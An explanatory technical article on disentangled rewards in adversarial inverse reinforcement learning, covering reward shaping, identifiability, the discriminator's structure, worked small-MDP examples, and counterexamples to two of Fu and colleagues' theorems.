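# Disentangled rewards in adversarial inverse reinforcement learning and the disabled-ant transfer experiments

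## What is a disentangled reward, and why would one be needed?

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) is a machine-learning method that infers a reward function, a rule that scores behavior by how well it serves the task, from recordings of an expert performing that task. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed it as a way to obtain a reward that stays useful after the environment changes. They call such a reward "disentangled", meaning that it captures the expert's goal and nothing about how the training environment works. They tested the method on simulated tasks, including a maze whose wall moves and a four-legged "ant" that loses the use of two legs.

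### Environments, policies and demonstrations

Researchers in reinforcement learning usually describe a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step the environment is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to a next state s′. The dynamics, written T(s′ | s, a), give the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. The MDP also has a distribution over starting states and a reward function, which gives the agent a number at every step. The reward may depend on the state alone, r(s), on the state and the action, r(s, a), or on the whole transition, r(s, a, s′). Which of these it depends on matters a great deal for transfer.

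A policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent aims for a high expected return, where the return is the sum of its rewards, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its undiscounted value. An optimal policy has the highest possible expected return. It depends on both the reward and the dynamics, so moving a wall can change the optimal actions even if the goal stays the same.

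Writing a reward function by hand is often hard. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that even putting a peg in a hole, with camera images as input, requires a non-trivial reward function. People can often demonstrate what they want more easily than they can specify it. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of the states an expert encountered and the actions the expert took. The direct way to use demonstrations is behavioral cloning, which trains a policy by supervised learning to take the expert's action in each state. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers a reward that would explain the expert's choices, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then train a policy on that reward.

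Learning a reward instead of copying a policy is useful mainly when the environment changes. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of drivers who demonstrate on a closed test track for a car that will run on city streets. Their steering commands are of little use in the city, but their goal of arriving without hitting anything still applies. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write that a cloned policy is tied to the dynamics of its training environment, while a reward can in principle transfer to unseen dynamics. The idea is as old as the field. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who wrote an early paper on IRL, as calling the reward the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition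 of the task".

All of this supposes that IRL finds the right reward, or one near enough to it.

### Why the demonstrations leave the reward open

Inverse reinforcement learning generally cannot find the right reward from demonstrations alone, because many rewards fit the same behavior. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes three reasons for this. A constant reward makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change which policies are optimal. And two substantively different rewards may both make the expert's behavior optimal in the one environment where it was observed.

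AIRL belongs to a family of methods that deal with the first two by changing the model of the expert. In place of an agent that always takes the best action, they assume one that maximizes reward plus a bonus for randomness:

E[ Σ γ^t ( r(s_t, a_t) + H(π(· | s_t)) ) ]

Here H is the entropy of the policy's choice in a state, which is largest when all actions are equally likely. The policy that maximizes this sum is the entropy-regularized, maximum-entropy or "soft" optimal policy. It picks each action with probability proportional to exp Q(s, a), where Q(s, a) is the expected value, bonuses included, of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. Good actions are therefore common, and poor ones are rare but never impossible. Taking logarithms gives an identity that AIRL relies on throughout:

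log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the value of the state under the same policy, and the difference on the right is the advantage of the action.

Gleave and Toyer motivate the model by noting that people rarely behave optimally and that the entropy term lets the algorithm treat their lapses as random mistakes. The model also reduces the ambiguity. Under a constant reward it predicts uniformly random behavior, so a constant reward no longer explains a purposeful expert. Doubling a reward makes the predicted behavior less random, so the data provide some evidence of the reward's scale. The model does not remove the ambiguity between rewards that differ in substance. Most of that ambiguity has a precise form, which comes from earlier work on a different problem.

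### Reward shaping

Reinforcement learning can be slow when rewards are rare, so engineers often add extra rewards as hints, but these can backfire. Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give the example of a bicycle on a short row of positions, where each move has a reward of -1 and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every move toward the goal, a move forward yields 2 and a move back yields -1, so the bicycle can shuttle between two positions indefinitely and gain 1 per round trip. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm reported the same failure in 1998 from a more complicated bicycle task. They rewarded their agent for driving toward the goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point.

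The repair is to take back on the return journey whatever the agent received on the way out. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, did this with a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to every state. The shaped reward is

r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

They proved that it has the same optimal policies as r, whatever function Φ is. Without discounting, the reason is easy to see, since the added terms sum to zero around any closed loop, a point that lecture slides from Brown University (2024) use as the intuition for the theorem. The general proof takes a few lines. The optimal Q-function of the original reward satisfies the Bellman equation:

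Q(s, a) = E[ r(s, a, s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

The expectation is over next states and the maximum over next actions a′. Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and inside the expectation add γΦ(s′) and subtract it again:

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max ( Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′) ) ]

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward, and Q − Φ solves it. Φ(s) is the same for every action available in s, so subtracting it does not change which action is best. Gleave and Toyer extend the argument to entropy-regularized agents, where a smoothed maximum replaces the ordinary one. The advantages do not change, so the whole policy stays the same.

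Neither proof assumes anything about the dynamics. The expectation can be taken over any distribution of next states, so a shaped reward of this form is safe in every environment with the same states and actions.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: any change to the reward other than shaping or multiplication by a positive constant may produce a suboptimal policy, unless one knows more about the MDP. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) describes shaping as the only additive change that always preserves the optimal policies. Shaping is a problem for IRL because if r explains the demonstrations, so does r̂ for every Φ, and more data from the same environment will not help tell them apart.

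In a single environment, the reward is ambiguous by more than shaping, because the environment's dynamics are known. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that an entropy-regularized expert's policy determines the reward up to shaping and S′-redistribution. An S′-redistribution is any change to the reward that keeps the expected reward of each state and action the same under that environment's dynamics. For example, it can raise the reward for one possible next state and lower it for another so that the average stays the same, or change the reward of an impossible transition by any amount. Sampled demonstrations, unlike the full policy, also provide no evidence about unreachable parts of the environment. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this kind of result to continuous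 states and actions.

A reward can explain the demonstrations perfectly while containing nothing beyond the expert's policy. One example is log π(a | s), the logarithm of that policy. An entropy-regularized agent does best on this reward by reproducing π, whatever the environment's dynamics. Training on it in a new environment therefore only recovers the old policy, which could have been copied directly. In a deterministic environment, log π(a | s) is also a shaped version of the true reward, with the value function V as the potential.

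### The three-state example

Fu and colleagues give a small example of this danger in an appendix. In state S, the agent can choose action a, which leads to state A, or action b, which leads to state B. From A or B, the only action leads back to S. The true reward is +1 for leaving A, −1 for leaving B, and zero in S, so the agent should keep choosing a.

We can shape this reward with Φ(S) = 0, Φ(A) = 1 and Φ(B) = −1, taking γ = 1. Going from S to A then gives a reward of 0 + 1 − 0 = +1, and going from S to B gives −1. Leaving A gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and leaving B gives −1 + 0 + 1 = 0. The agent now receives the reward one step earlier, when it enters A or B rather than when it leaves, but every round trip has the same total as before.

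There are two ways to write this shaped reward. One gives +1 for entering A and −1 for entering B, whichever action brought the agent there. The other gives +1 for taking action a in S and −1 for taking action b in S. The two versions give the same rewards in the original environment, because a always leads to A and b always leads to B. Then the dynamics change so that a leads to B and b leads to A.

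| Round trip from S | True reward | Shaped reward, paid on the actual next state | Shaped reward, paid on state and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: action a, through A | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Original: action b, through B | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Swapped: action a, through B | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Swapped: action b, through A | +1 | +1 | −1 |

In the swapped environment, an agent that trains on the state-action version will choose a, pass through B, and lose 1 unit of true reward on every trip, while one that trains on the next-state version will switch to b.

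Klassen notes that for γ = 1 the shaping theorem assumes an absorbing state, which the agent is certain to reach and can never leave. The loop in this example has no such state, but discounting removes the need for one. With γ = 0.9 and the same potentials, the shaped reward is +0.9 or −0.9 in S and still zero in A or B. An entropy-regularized expert then takes action a in S about 86% of the time. After the swap, an agent optimizing the true reward would take a about 14% of the time. An agent optimizing the learned state-action reward would still take it about 86% of the time, as a behavioral clone would, so the learned reward has become a copy of the policy.

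So shaping as such is harmless. The harm comes from using the old dynamics to replace "the state the agent reached" with "the state this action used to reach". Fu and colleagues give the general form for deterministic dynamics, where T(s, a) is the single next state:

r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + γΦ(T(s, a)) − Φ(s)

The reward now depends on the training environment's T, so under new dynamics T′ the extra terms are in general no longer shaping terms. Fu and colleagues introduce this as a problem with shaped rewards r̂(s, a, s′) in general, which is too broad, since Gleave and Toyer's theorem covers exactly those rewards under all dynamics. The problem does arise for rewards on state and action, which Fu and colleagues use in both of the cases they work through. Skalse and colleagues observe that in a deterministic environment, a learner whose reward can depend on the action can absorb any shaping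 term, because the state and action determine the next state.

Giving the learner the next state as an input is not enough by itself. In the original three-state environment, action a never leads to B, so the demonstrations give no information about that transition's reward. A learned r(s, a, s′) could assign it the value of a true shaping term, +1, or any other number and fit the data equally well. Gleave and Toyer attach the same warning to their derivation, noting that two rewards with the same policy are guaranteed to differ by a shaping term only on transitions that can occur. Skalse and colleagues consider assigning an arbitrary number to each state and action whose next-state probabilities differ between the source environment (where the reward was learned) and the target environment (where it will be used). They prove that some reward function fits the source behavior perfectly and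 has exactly those numbers as its expected rewards in the target. They conclude that such data cannot guarantee transfer when the dynamics differ in enough places, although the result depends on letting the reward vary with the next state.

### The definition

Fu and colleagues' Definition 5.1 states what a learner would have to achieve to escape all this. Let r be the true reward and 𝒯 a set of dynamics. A learned reward r′ is disentangled with respect to r and 𝒯 if, for every T in 𝒯,

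π*_{r′,T}(a | s) = π*_{r,T}(a | s)

where π*_{r,T} is the optimal policy for reward r under dynamics T. In words, training on the learned reward must give the same policy as training on the true one, in every environment in the set.

The definition compares policies, so a learned reward can differ from the true one by a constant, or by a shaping term on the actual next state, and still be disentangled. Whether a reward is disentangled also depends on the set of dynamics 𝒯, so the claim is incomplete unless it specifies 𝒯. If 𝒯 contains only the training dynamics, any reward that reproduces the expert's policy is disentangled, including the logarithm of that policy. In the three-state example, the state-action reward is disentangled when 𝒯 contains only the original dynamics, but not when it also includes the swapped ones.

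The condition is also all or nothing. A reward that yields a slightly worse policy in just one environment of the set fails it, as does one that sends the agent to B forever. Fu and colleagues left a version that allows for suboptimality to future work. Villin and colleagues use a graded measure of this kind. For each environment in a set, they take the policy that is optimal for the learned reward and compute how far its value under the true reward, including the entropy bonus, falls short of the best possible. They then report the largest shortfall.

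## How does adversarial inverse reinforcement learning learn a reward?

AIRL trains a policy to imitate the expert while training a classifier, called the discriminator, to distinguish the expert's steps from the policy's. The learned reward is part of the discriminator. Fu and colleagues adapted this method from earlier work that compared whole trajectories, changing it to compare single steps. The single-step version imitates well but learns a reward tied to the training environment, so they split the learned function into a reward and a shaping term.

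### The trajectory-level discriminator

A trajectory τ is the full sequence of states and actions in one episode. In a deterministic environment without discounting, an entropy-regularized expert produces each possible trajectory from a given start with probability

p(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

where R(τ) is the trajectory's total reward and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible trajectories. Maximum-entropy IRL looks for the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable. Each update raises the reward along the expert's trajectories and lowers it along those that an optimal policy for the current reward would produce. Finding that optimal policy means solving a whole reinforcement learning problem after every update, which is far too slow for a simulated robot.

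Guided cost learning, an algorithm from 2016, takes a shortcut. It keeps a single policy, improves it a little after each reward update, and estimates Z from that policy's trajectories, weighting them to correct for the policy not yet being optimal. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, showed that this procedure is equivalent to training a particular kind of generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN has a generator, which produces samples, and a discriminator, which estimates the probability that a sample came from the real data. For trajectories, the real data are the demonstrations and the generator is the policy. If π(τ) is the probability that the policy produces τ, the best possible discriminator is

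D(τ) = p(τ) / (p(τ) + π(τ))

An ordinary GAN trains a network to output this ratio directly, because nobody can compute the generator's probabilities. A policy does supply its own probabilities, however. Finn and colleagues therefore put the known π(τ) into the formula and let the network learn only the rest. In Fu and colleagues' notation,

D(τ) = exp(f(τ)) / (exp(f(τ)) + π(τ))

where f(τ) is the learned total reward minus log Z. In code, the only change to a normal classifier is to subtract log π(τ) before the final sigmoid, the function that turns a score into a probability. The discriminator is now optimal when exp(f(τ)) = p(τ), whatever the policy happens to be, and Finn and colleagues suggested that this independence could make training much more stable. They also proved that the discriminator's loss has the same gradient as the maximum-entropy IRL objective.

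Their paper contains no experiments. Fu and colleagues implemented the method, as far as they knew for the first time, and named it GAN-GCL (generative adversarial network guided cost learning). It performed poorly on an ordinary imitation task with the simulated ant and 50 demonstrations, scoring 460.6, while AIRL scored 1,238.6 and the expert 1,537.9. Fu and colleagues report that a discriminator trained on whole trajectories easily overfits and gives the policy a poor learning signal. This is plausible because 50 demonstrations give such a discriminator only 50 expert examples, while a single-step discriminator gets one from every recorded step.

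### The single-step discriminator

The single-step version replaces the trajectory with one state and one action:

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s))

D is above one half when exp(f) is larger than the policy's probability for the action, and below one half when exp(f) is smaller. Computing D requires that probability, so the *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AIRL)* code in imitation, a widely used software library, raises an error if the policy cannot provide it.

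The policy trains on the signal log D − log(1 − D). Both terms have the same denominator, which cancels:

log D − log(1 − D) = log exp(f(s, a)) − log π(a | s) = f(s, a) − log π(a | s)

Suppose exp(f) = 0.8 for some action and the policy takes that action with probability 0.5. Then D = 0.8 / 1.3 ≈ 0.615, and the signal is log(0.8 / 0.5) ≈ 0.47. If the policy's probability rises to 0.9 while f stays the same, D falls to about 0.47 and the signal to about −0.12. The signal is positive when the policy's probability for an action is below exp(f) and negative when it is above.

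Averaged over the policy's own actions, −log π(a | s) is the policy's entropy. Maximizing the sum of these signals is therefore the same as maximizing the sum of f plus an entropy bonus, which is the entropy-regularized objective with f in place of the reward. (In their background section, Fu and colleagues print the trajectory-level signal with its sign reversed, but their algorithm and appendix have it right.)

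AIRL departs from standard adversarial training, as Arenz and Neumann (2020) point out in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods*. A GAN normally holds the discriminator fixed while it updates the generator. In AIRL, that would mean keeping the old policy in the discriminator's log π term until the update ends. AIRL instead lets the term change with the policy, and Arenz and Neumann conclude that the method is better understood as non-adversarial.

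What does f converge to? Write ρ_E(s) and ρ_π(s) for how often the expert and the learner visit state s, and π_E for the expert's policy. The expert then produces the pair (s, a) at the rate ρ_E(s) π_E(a | s), and the learner at the rate ρ_π(s) π(a | s). The best discriminator for a given policy is the expert's rate divided by the sum of the two. Setting this equal to AIRL's formula and solving for f gives

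f(s, a) = log π_E(a | s) + log( ρ_E(s) / ρ_π(s) )

Arenz and Neumann derive an equivalent expression, which shows that during training f combines the expert's log policy with a bonus for states that the expert visits more often than the learner does. If the expert takes an action 80% of the time in a state that both visit equally often, exp(f) = 0.8. If the learner visits the state twice as often as the expert, exp(f) = 0.4.

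The drawback of moving to single steps is that the optimal f depends on the current policy, which it does not in GAN-GCL. Fu and colleagues describe a related problem in an appendix. A reward taken from the end of training can be hard to optimize from scratch, because it has been fitted to the latest policy and may have lost the signal it gave to earlier ones. To reduce this problem, they trained the discriminator on policy samples from the previous 20 iterations as well as the current one.

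Once the learner's behavior matches the expert's, the two visit every state equally often and the second term disappears. D is then one half everywhere, and

f(s, a) = log π_E(a | s) = A(s, a)

Here A = Q − V is the expert's advantage.

### Why the advantage is a poor reward to transfer

Fu and colleagues call the advantage a valid optimal reward, but a heavily "entangled" one. It equals log π_E, the reward that merely returns the old policy whatever the dynamics. The proof takes a few lines and starts from the entropy-regularized, or "soft", Bellman equation for the value of a state:

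V(s) = log Σ_a exp( r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] )

If the reward r is log π_E(a | s), then V = 0 for every state solves the equation. With V = 0, the right-hand side becomes log Σ_a π_E(a | s), which is log 1 = 0 because the expert's action probabilities add up to 1. Gleave and Toyer cite earlier work showing that this is the only solution for γ below 1. So Q(s, a) = log π_E(a | s), and the optimal policy, exp(Q − V), is π_E.

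The dynamics enter this calculation only through E[V(s′)], the average value of the next state. When every state has value zero, that average is zero under any dynamics, so an agent trained on log π_E has no reason to prefer one next state to another. The expert chose its actions for their long-term consequences in the old environment, and this reward turns those consequences into immediate scores for the actions. The scores stay the same even when moving a wall or removing a leg changes the consequences.

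The advantage is one of many rewards that fit the expert's policy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give a formula for all of them. For any function v that assigns a number to each state, the reward

r(s, a) = log π_E(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

makes π_E optimal and has v as its value function. Setting v = 0 gives log π_E, and setting v to the expert's true value function gives the true reward. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on the same description, with log π_E as the starting point to which it adds the terms in v.

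With n states and k actions, there are n × k reward values to find. The policy provides only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. This leaves n numbers free. Cao and colleagues observe that these can be taken to be the values v(s), about which the policy gives no direct information. To recover the true reward, a method needs some other way to choose v.

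### Splitting the learned function in two

AIRL's way is to build the formula into the discriminator and restrict what the reward can depend on. Fu and colleagues write f as

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

and use it in the same discriminator as before, exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)). The function g is meant to be the reward, and the other two terms have the form of reward shaping, with h as the potential. Both g and h are learned, and they are trained together.

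The true reward can fit into this form without any loss. In a deterministic environment whose true reward depends only on the state, Q(s, a) = r(s) + γV(s′), and the advantage is

A(s, a) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)

Setting g = r and h = V therefore makes f equal to the advantage on every possible transition. The discriminator is then at its optimum, and h contains the part of the advantage that depends on the old dynamics.

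Gleave and Toyer explain that f cannot be a function of the state alone, because at the optimum it has to equal the advantage, which differs from one action to another. So f needs the action or the next state as an input. The shaping term provides the next state, and g can then ignore the action.

Fu and colleagues also test a version in which g takes the action as an input. The shaping term does not ensure that this version learns the true reward, because setting g(s, a) = log π_E(a | s) and h = 0 makes the discriminator just as accurate as using the true reward and value function, and the training objective favors neither solution. Restricting g to the state rules out the advantage as the learned reward. Whether it also rules out every other wrong reward depends on conditions on the dynamics, which the next section examines.

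### The training loop

The full procedure, Algorithm 1 in Fu and colleagues' paper, runs as follows.

1. Record the expert's trajectories.
2. Start with an untrained policy π and untrained functions g and h.
3. Run π in the source environment and record its trajectories.
4. Train the discriminator to separate the expert's transitions from the policy's. This step changes g and h but not π.
5. Use the updated discriminator to compute the signal log D − log(1 − D).
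6. Improve π on this signal with any reinforcement learning algorithm, and go back to step 3.

Step 4 is logistic regression, the standard way to fit a two-class classifier. Each expert transition pushes f up with weight 1 − D, and each policy transition pushes it down with weight D. At D ≈ 0.615, as in the earlier example, these weights are 0.385 and 0.615. If the two kinds of transition occur equally often, the pushes balance only at D = 1/2. Pushing f up raises the reward g(s) of the state the agent left, lowers that state's potential h(s), and raises the next state's potential h(s′).

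For step 6 on the simulated robots, Fu and colleagues used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how much each update can change the policy. On small problems with a known table of states, they solved the soft Bellman equation directly.

No one has proved that this loop ends at the optimum. Fu and colleagues argue in an appendix that the discriminator's update follows the gradient of maximum-entropy IRL when the policy is optimal for the current f. Arenz and Neumann object that this argument also requires the policy to match the expert already, which would leave nothing to learn. Gleave and Toyer prove a similar result for deterministic environments without discounting, but they assume that f is already an advantage function and note that nothing guarantees this during training.

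Arenz and Neumann offer a different justification. If the discriminator is optimal for the current policy, then any new policy that scores higher on the current f plus an entropy bonus also brings the learner's distribution of states and actions closer to the expert's. This holds even for large policy updates, whereas standard adversarial methods need small ones. The result is useful for imitation, but it doesn't cover g, because Arenz and Neumann treat the split of f into g and h as irrelevant to their analysis. Even when their guarantees hold, a learner could reach the expert's behavior with the wrong reward.

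After training, only g is used in the target environment, where a new policy trains on it from scratch. The discriminator, h and the old policy are no longer needed. The imitation library also separates the reward from the shaping in its code. Its training reward is the whole network, including the shaping, while its test reward is the underlying network without it.

In theory, keeping h would do no harm, because shaping on the state the agent actually reaches never changes the optimal policy. In practice, a policy never trains to perfection, and h can steer it toward the old route, which may now be blocked, because h approximates the value function of the old environment. The same choice exists during AIRL training. econirl's *AIRL*, the documentation of a software package for estimating rewards from observed decisions, describes one option that trains the policy on g alone and another that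 trains it on the shaped score.

### A two-state example

We can check all of this by hand in an example with two states. State 1 has a reward of 1 and state 2 has a reward of 0. In each state the agent can choose "stay" or "switch", and both actions always work. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

Whichever state the agent is in, it can reach either state next. The soft Bellman equation therefore has the same second term for both:

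V(1) = 1 + log( exp(0.9 V(1)) + exp(0.9 V(2)) )

V(2) = 0 + log( exp(0.9 V(1)) + exp(0.9 V(2)) )

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives V(1) = V(2) + 1. Substituting this into the second equation gives V(2) = 0.9 V(2) + log(1 + exp(0.9)), so V(2) ≈ 12.41 and V(1) ≈ 13.41. These values are higher than the rewards alone could produce because they include the entropy bonuses. Starting from state 1, the expected discounted reward is about 7.40, and the bonuses add the other 6.01.

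The expert goes to state 1 with probability exp(0.9) / (1 + exp(0.9)) ≈ 0.711, and to state 2 with probability 0.289. It therefore chooses "stay" 71.1% of the time in state 1 and "switch" 71.1% of the time in state 2. We can now set g = r and h = V, and compare f with the logarithm of these probabilities.

| State and action | Next state | f = g(s) + 0.9 h(s′) − h(s) | Expert's probability | Its logarithm |
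|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, stay | 1 | 1 + 12.07 − 13.41 = −0.34 | 0.711 | −0.34 |
| 1, switch | 2 | 1 + 11.17 − 13.41 = −1.24 | 0.289 | −1.24 |
| 2, stay | 2 | 0 + 11.17 − 12.41 = −1.24 | 0.289 | −1.24 |
| 2, switch | 1 | 0 + 12.07 − 12.41 = −0.34 | 0.711 | −0.34 |

The two agree in every row, so D is one half everywhere and the discriminator has nothing left to correct.

We can also run the calculation backwards, from the policy to the reward, using Cao and colleagues' formula. The policy fixes two of the four reward values and leaves v(1) and v(2) free. If the reward may not depend on the action, "stay" and "switch" must have the same reward in state 1:

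−0.34 + v(1) − 0.9 v(1) = −1.24 + v(1) − 0.9 v(2)

This gives v(1) − v(2) = 1, and state 2 gives the same equation. The recovered reward of state 1 is then 1 higher than that of state 2, which is correct. Only a constant added to both rewards remains unknown, and it doesn't affect behavior. In this example, at least, the state-only restriction provides the information about v that the policy doesn't provide.

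Swapping the effects of the two actions makes "stay" move the agent to the other state and "switch" keep it where it is. The table compares a policy trained on g with one trained on log π_E(a | s), both in the swapped environment.

| After the swap | Trained on g | Trained on log π_E |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "stay" in state 1 | 0.289 | 0.711 |
| Probability of "switch" in state 2 | 0.289 | 0.711 |
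| Probability that the next state is state 1 | 0.711 | 0.289 |
| Expected discounted true reward, starting in state 1 | 7.40 | 3.60 |

An agent trained on g reverses its choice of actions and loses no return. If it is trained on log π_E, the transferred advantage, it repeats the old choices, which now lead to the wrong state. Picking actions at random would yield 5.50, so transferring the advantage is worse than giving the agent no reward.

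The full f is computed from the state the agent actually reaches, so it would also have worked after the swap, as the next-state version of the shaped reward did in the three-state example.

Fu and colleagues ran a larger test of the same kind on randomly generated problems with 16 states and 4 actions, where only state 0 had a reward. AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant when g depended only on the state, but learned a shaped advantage when g could also depend on the action. They then drew new transition probabilities and trained again on each learned reward. The state-only reward led to optimal performance, while the state-action reward led to performance only slightly better than random choice.

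The econirl documentation reports a less accurate recovery on another synthetic problem of that size, with 24,000 observations and 150 rounds of training. The learned policy was almost exactly right, with a total variation distance of 0.006 from the true one (0 means identical and 1 means no overlap). The normalized error in the reward was about 0.10. The two measures are not directly comparable, but the reward evidently still had a noticeable error despite the close imitation. The documentation also reports a very small loss, 0.0038, after a change in the transitions, but this comes from running the old policy unchanged, so it measures policy transfer and does not test the learned reward.

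## When does the theory guarantee that the learned reward will transfer?

The guarantee holds for deterministic environments. If the true reward depends only on the state, the expert is optimal, the discriminator reaches its optimum and the dynamics meet a condition called decomposability, then AIRL's g equals the true reward up to a constant. Fu and colleagues prove this as Theorem C.1. They also state that the guarantee extends to random dynamics (Theorem 5.1) and that only state-only rewards can be disentangled under all dynamics (Theorem 5.2), but small counterexamples show that both theorems are false as stated.

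### The decomposability condition

Fu and colleagues call two states "1-step linked" if some state, possibly one of the two, can lead to each of them in one step with positive probability. If one state is linked to a second, and the second to a third, then the first is also linked to the third. The dynamics are decomposable if every state is linked to every other.

The two-state world with the actions "stay" and "switch" satisfies the condition, because either state can follow either state. The three-state loop from S to A or B and back fails. A and B are linked because both can follow S, but S can follow only A or B, which lead only to S, so S is not linked to any other state.

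This failure has consequences even for state-only rewards. The true reward of the loop is 0 in S, +1 in A and −1 in B. Suppose γ = 0.9, and an altered reward adds 2 in S and subtracts 2/0.9 ≈ 2.22 in A and B. The agent alternates between S and the other two states, so the discounted changes cancel on every round trip, and an entropy-regularized expert takes action a about 86% of the time on either reward. If the dynamics then change so that action b leaves the agent in S, the optimal agent takes a about 55% of the time on the true reward but only about 5% of the time on the altered reward, which gives it 2 for every step it stays in S.

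Fu and colleagues mention one way to meet the condition. If the agent can get from any state to any other, it is enough to add an action that lets the agent stay put in every state. Each state is then linked to all its successors, and through them to every other state.

### The proof for deterministic dynamics

The main tool is Lemma B.1. Suppose that four functions satisfy

a(s) + b(s′) = c(s) + d(s′)

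on every transition from s to s′ that can occur. Under decomposability, a and c then differ only by a constant, and so do b and d. To see why, rearrange the equation as a(s) − c(s) = d(s′) − b(s′). The left side does not depend on s′, so d − b has the same value at every successor of s. Linked states therefore have the same value of d − b, and since all states are linked, d − b is constant everywhere. The left side must then be constant too. (Fu and colleagues have a sign wrong in the rearrangement, which does not affect the argument.)

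Theorem C.1 applies the lemma to the discriminator. At the optimum, f equals the expert's advantage:

g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)

Write u = V − h for the error in the learned value function. The equation becomes

g(s) − r(s) = γu(s′) − u(s)

The left side again does not depend on s′, so u is the same at all successors of s, and by the chain of links it equals some constant k everywhere. The learned reward is therefore g(s) = r(s) − (1 − γ)k, which is the true reward minus a constant, and h is the true value function minus k.

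The derivation uses each assumption. The true reward must depend only on the state, or the right side of the first equation would contain a term that g cannot represent. The expert must be optimal in the entropy-regularized sense, so that the logarithm of its policy is an advantage. The equation must also hold on every possible transition, so g and h must be flexible enough to fit it, and the demonstrations must cover the whole environment.

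The leftover constant is harmless only if the agent cannot change how long an episode lasts. Gleave and Toyer cite a finding that a fixed positive reward per step is enough to produce seemingly competent behavior in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. Adding a constant to a reward can therefore make an agent prolong an episode that it would otherwise try to end. Gleave and Toyer recommend fixed-length episodes for comparing algorithms. In theory, the problem also disappears if the end of an episode counts as another state with its own learned reward.

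### Why Theorem 5.1 fails under random dynamics

Theorem 5.1 applies to any IRL method, including AIRL. If the true reward r(s) is state-only, the dynamics are decomposable, and the method has found a state-only reward r′(s) with the same optimal policy as r, then r′ is disentangled with respect to all dynamics. The theorem does not require the dynamics to be deterministic.

The proof begins correctly. Two rewards give the same entropy-regularized policy exactly when their Q-functions differ by a function of the state, which we can call f(s) (it is unrelated to the discriminator's f). Substituting Q − f into the soft Bellman equation gives, for every state and every action,

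r′(s) = r(s) + γE[f(s′) | s, a] − f(s)

Fu and colleagues then write that all successors of s must have the same potential f. This is right in a deterministic environment, because each action has one successor and the expected potential is f at that successor. In a random environment, the equation requires only that the expected potential be the same for every action, so individual successors can have different potentials.

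The smallest counterexample has two states and at least two actions. Every action leads to each state with probability 1/2, so all states are linked. Let r be 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, and let r′ be the reverse. Actions have no effect, so the optimal policy under both rewards chooses among them uniformly at random. The potential f = (1, −1) satisfies the equation above because its expected value after any action is 0, and every premise of the theorem holds.

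If we move both rewards to the deterministic world with "stay" and "switch", an agent trained on r heads mostly for state 1. An agent trained on r′ heads just as often for state 2, which earns it less true reward than random behavior would.

*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) gives a version with any number of states. When every action leads to every state with equal probability, raising the reward of one state by 10 does not change the optimal policy, so nobody can tell that reward from a constant one by watching the expert.

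The theorem also fails in environments where actions matter. Suppose that in each of three states the action "safe" leads to state 2, while "gamble" leads to state 1 or state 3 with probability 1/2 each. At γ = 0.9, the expert gambles about 61% of the time whether only state 1 has a reward of 1 or only state 3 does. The demonstrations therefore show that gambling is worthwhile, but not which outcome is rewarded. The agent would need to know this in a new environment where it can choose the outcome.

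AIRL's discriminator takes individual next states as input, which narrows the rewards that AIRL could learn in these worlds. In the coin-flip world, the optimal discriminator requires g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) to be the same on all four transitions, which forces g to be constant. In the gambling world, the optimal discriminator forces g to be equal in states 1 and 3 and half a unit lower in state 2. AIRL would therefore still learn the wrong reward, but instead of the reversed reward it would learn one that divides credit evenly among the outcomes the expert could not control.

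The difficulty is worse when several actions can lead to the same next state with different probabilities. The state-only version of f does not depend on the action, so it generally cannot equal log π_E(a | s), and the discriminator's output cannot settle at one half even after perfect imitation. Fu and colleagues suggest viewing f in random environments as a single-sample estimate of the advantage, but they do not prove that g then approaches the true reward.

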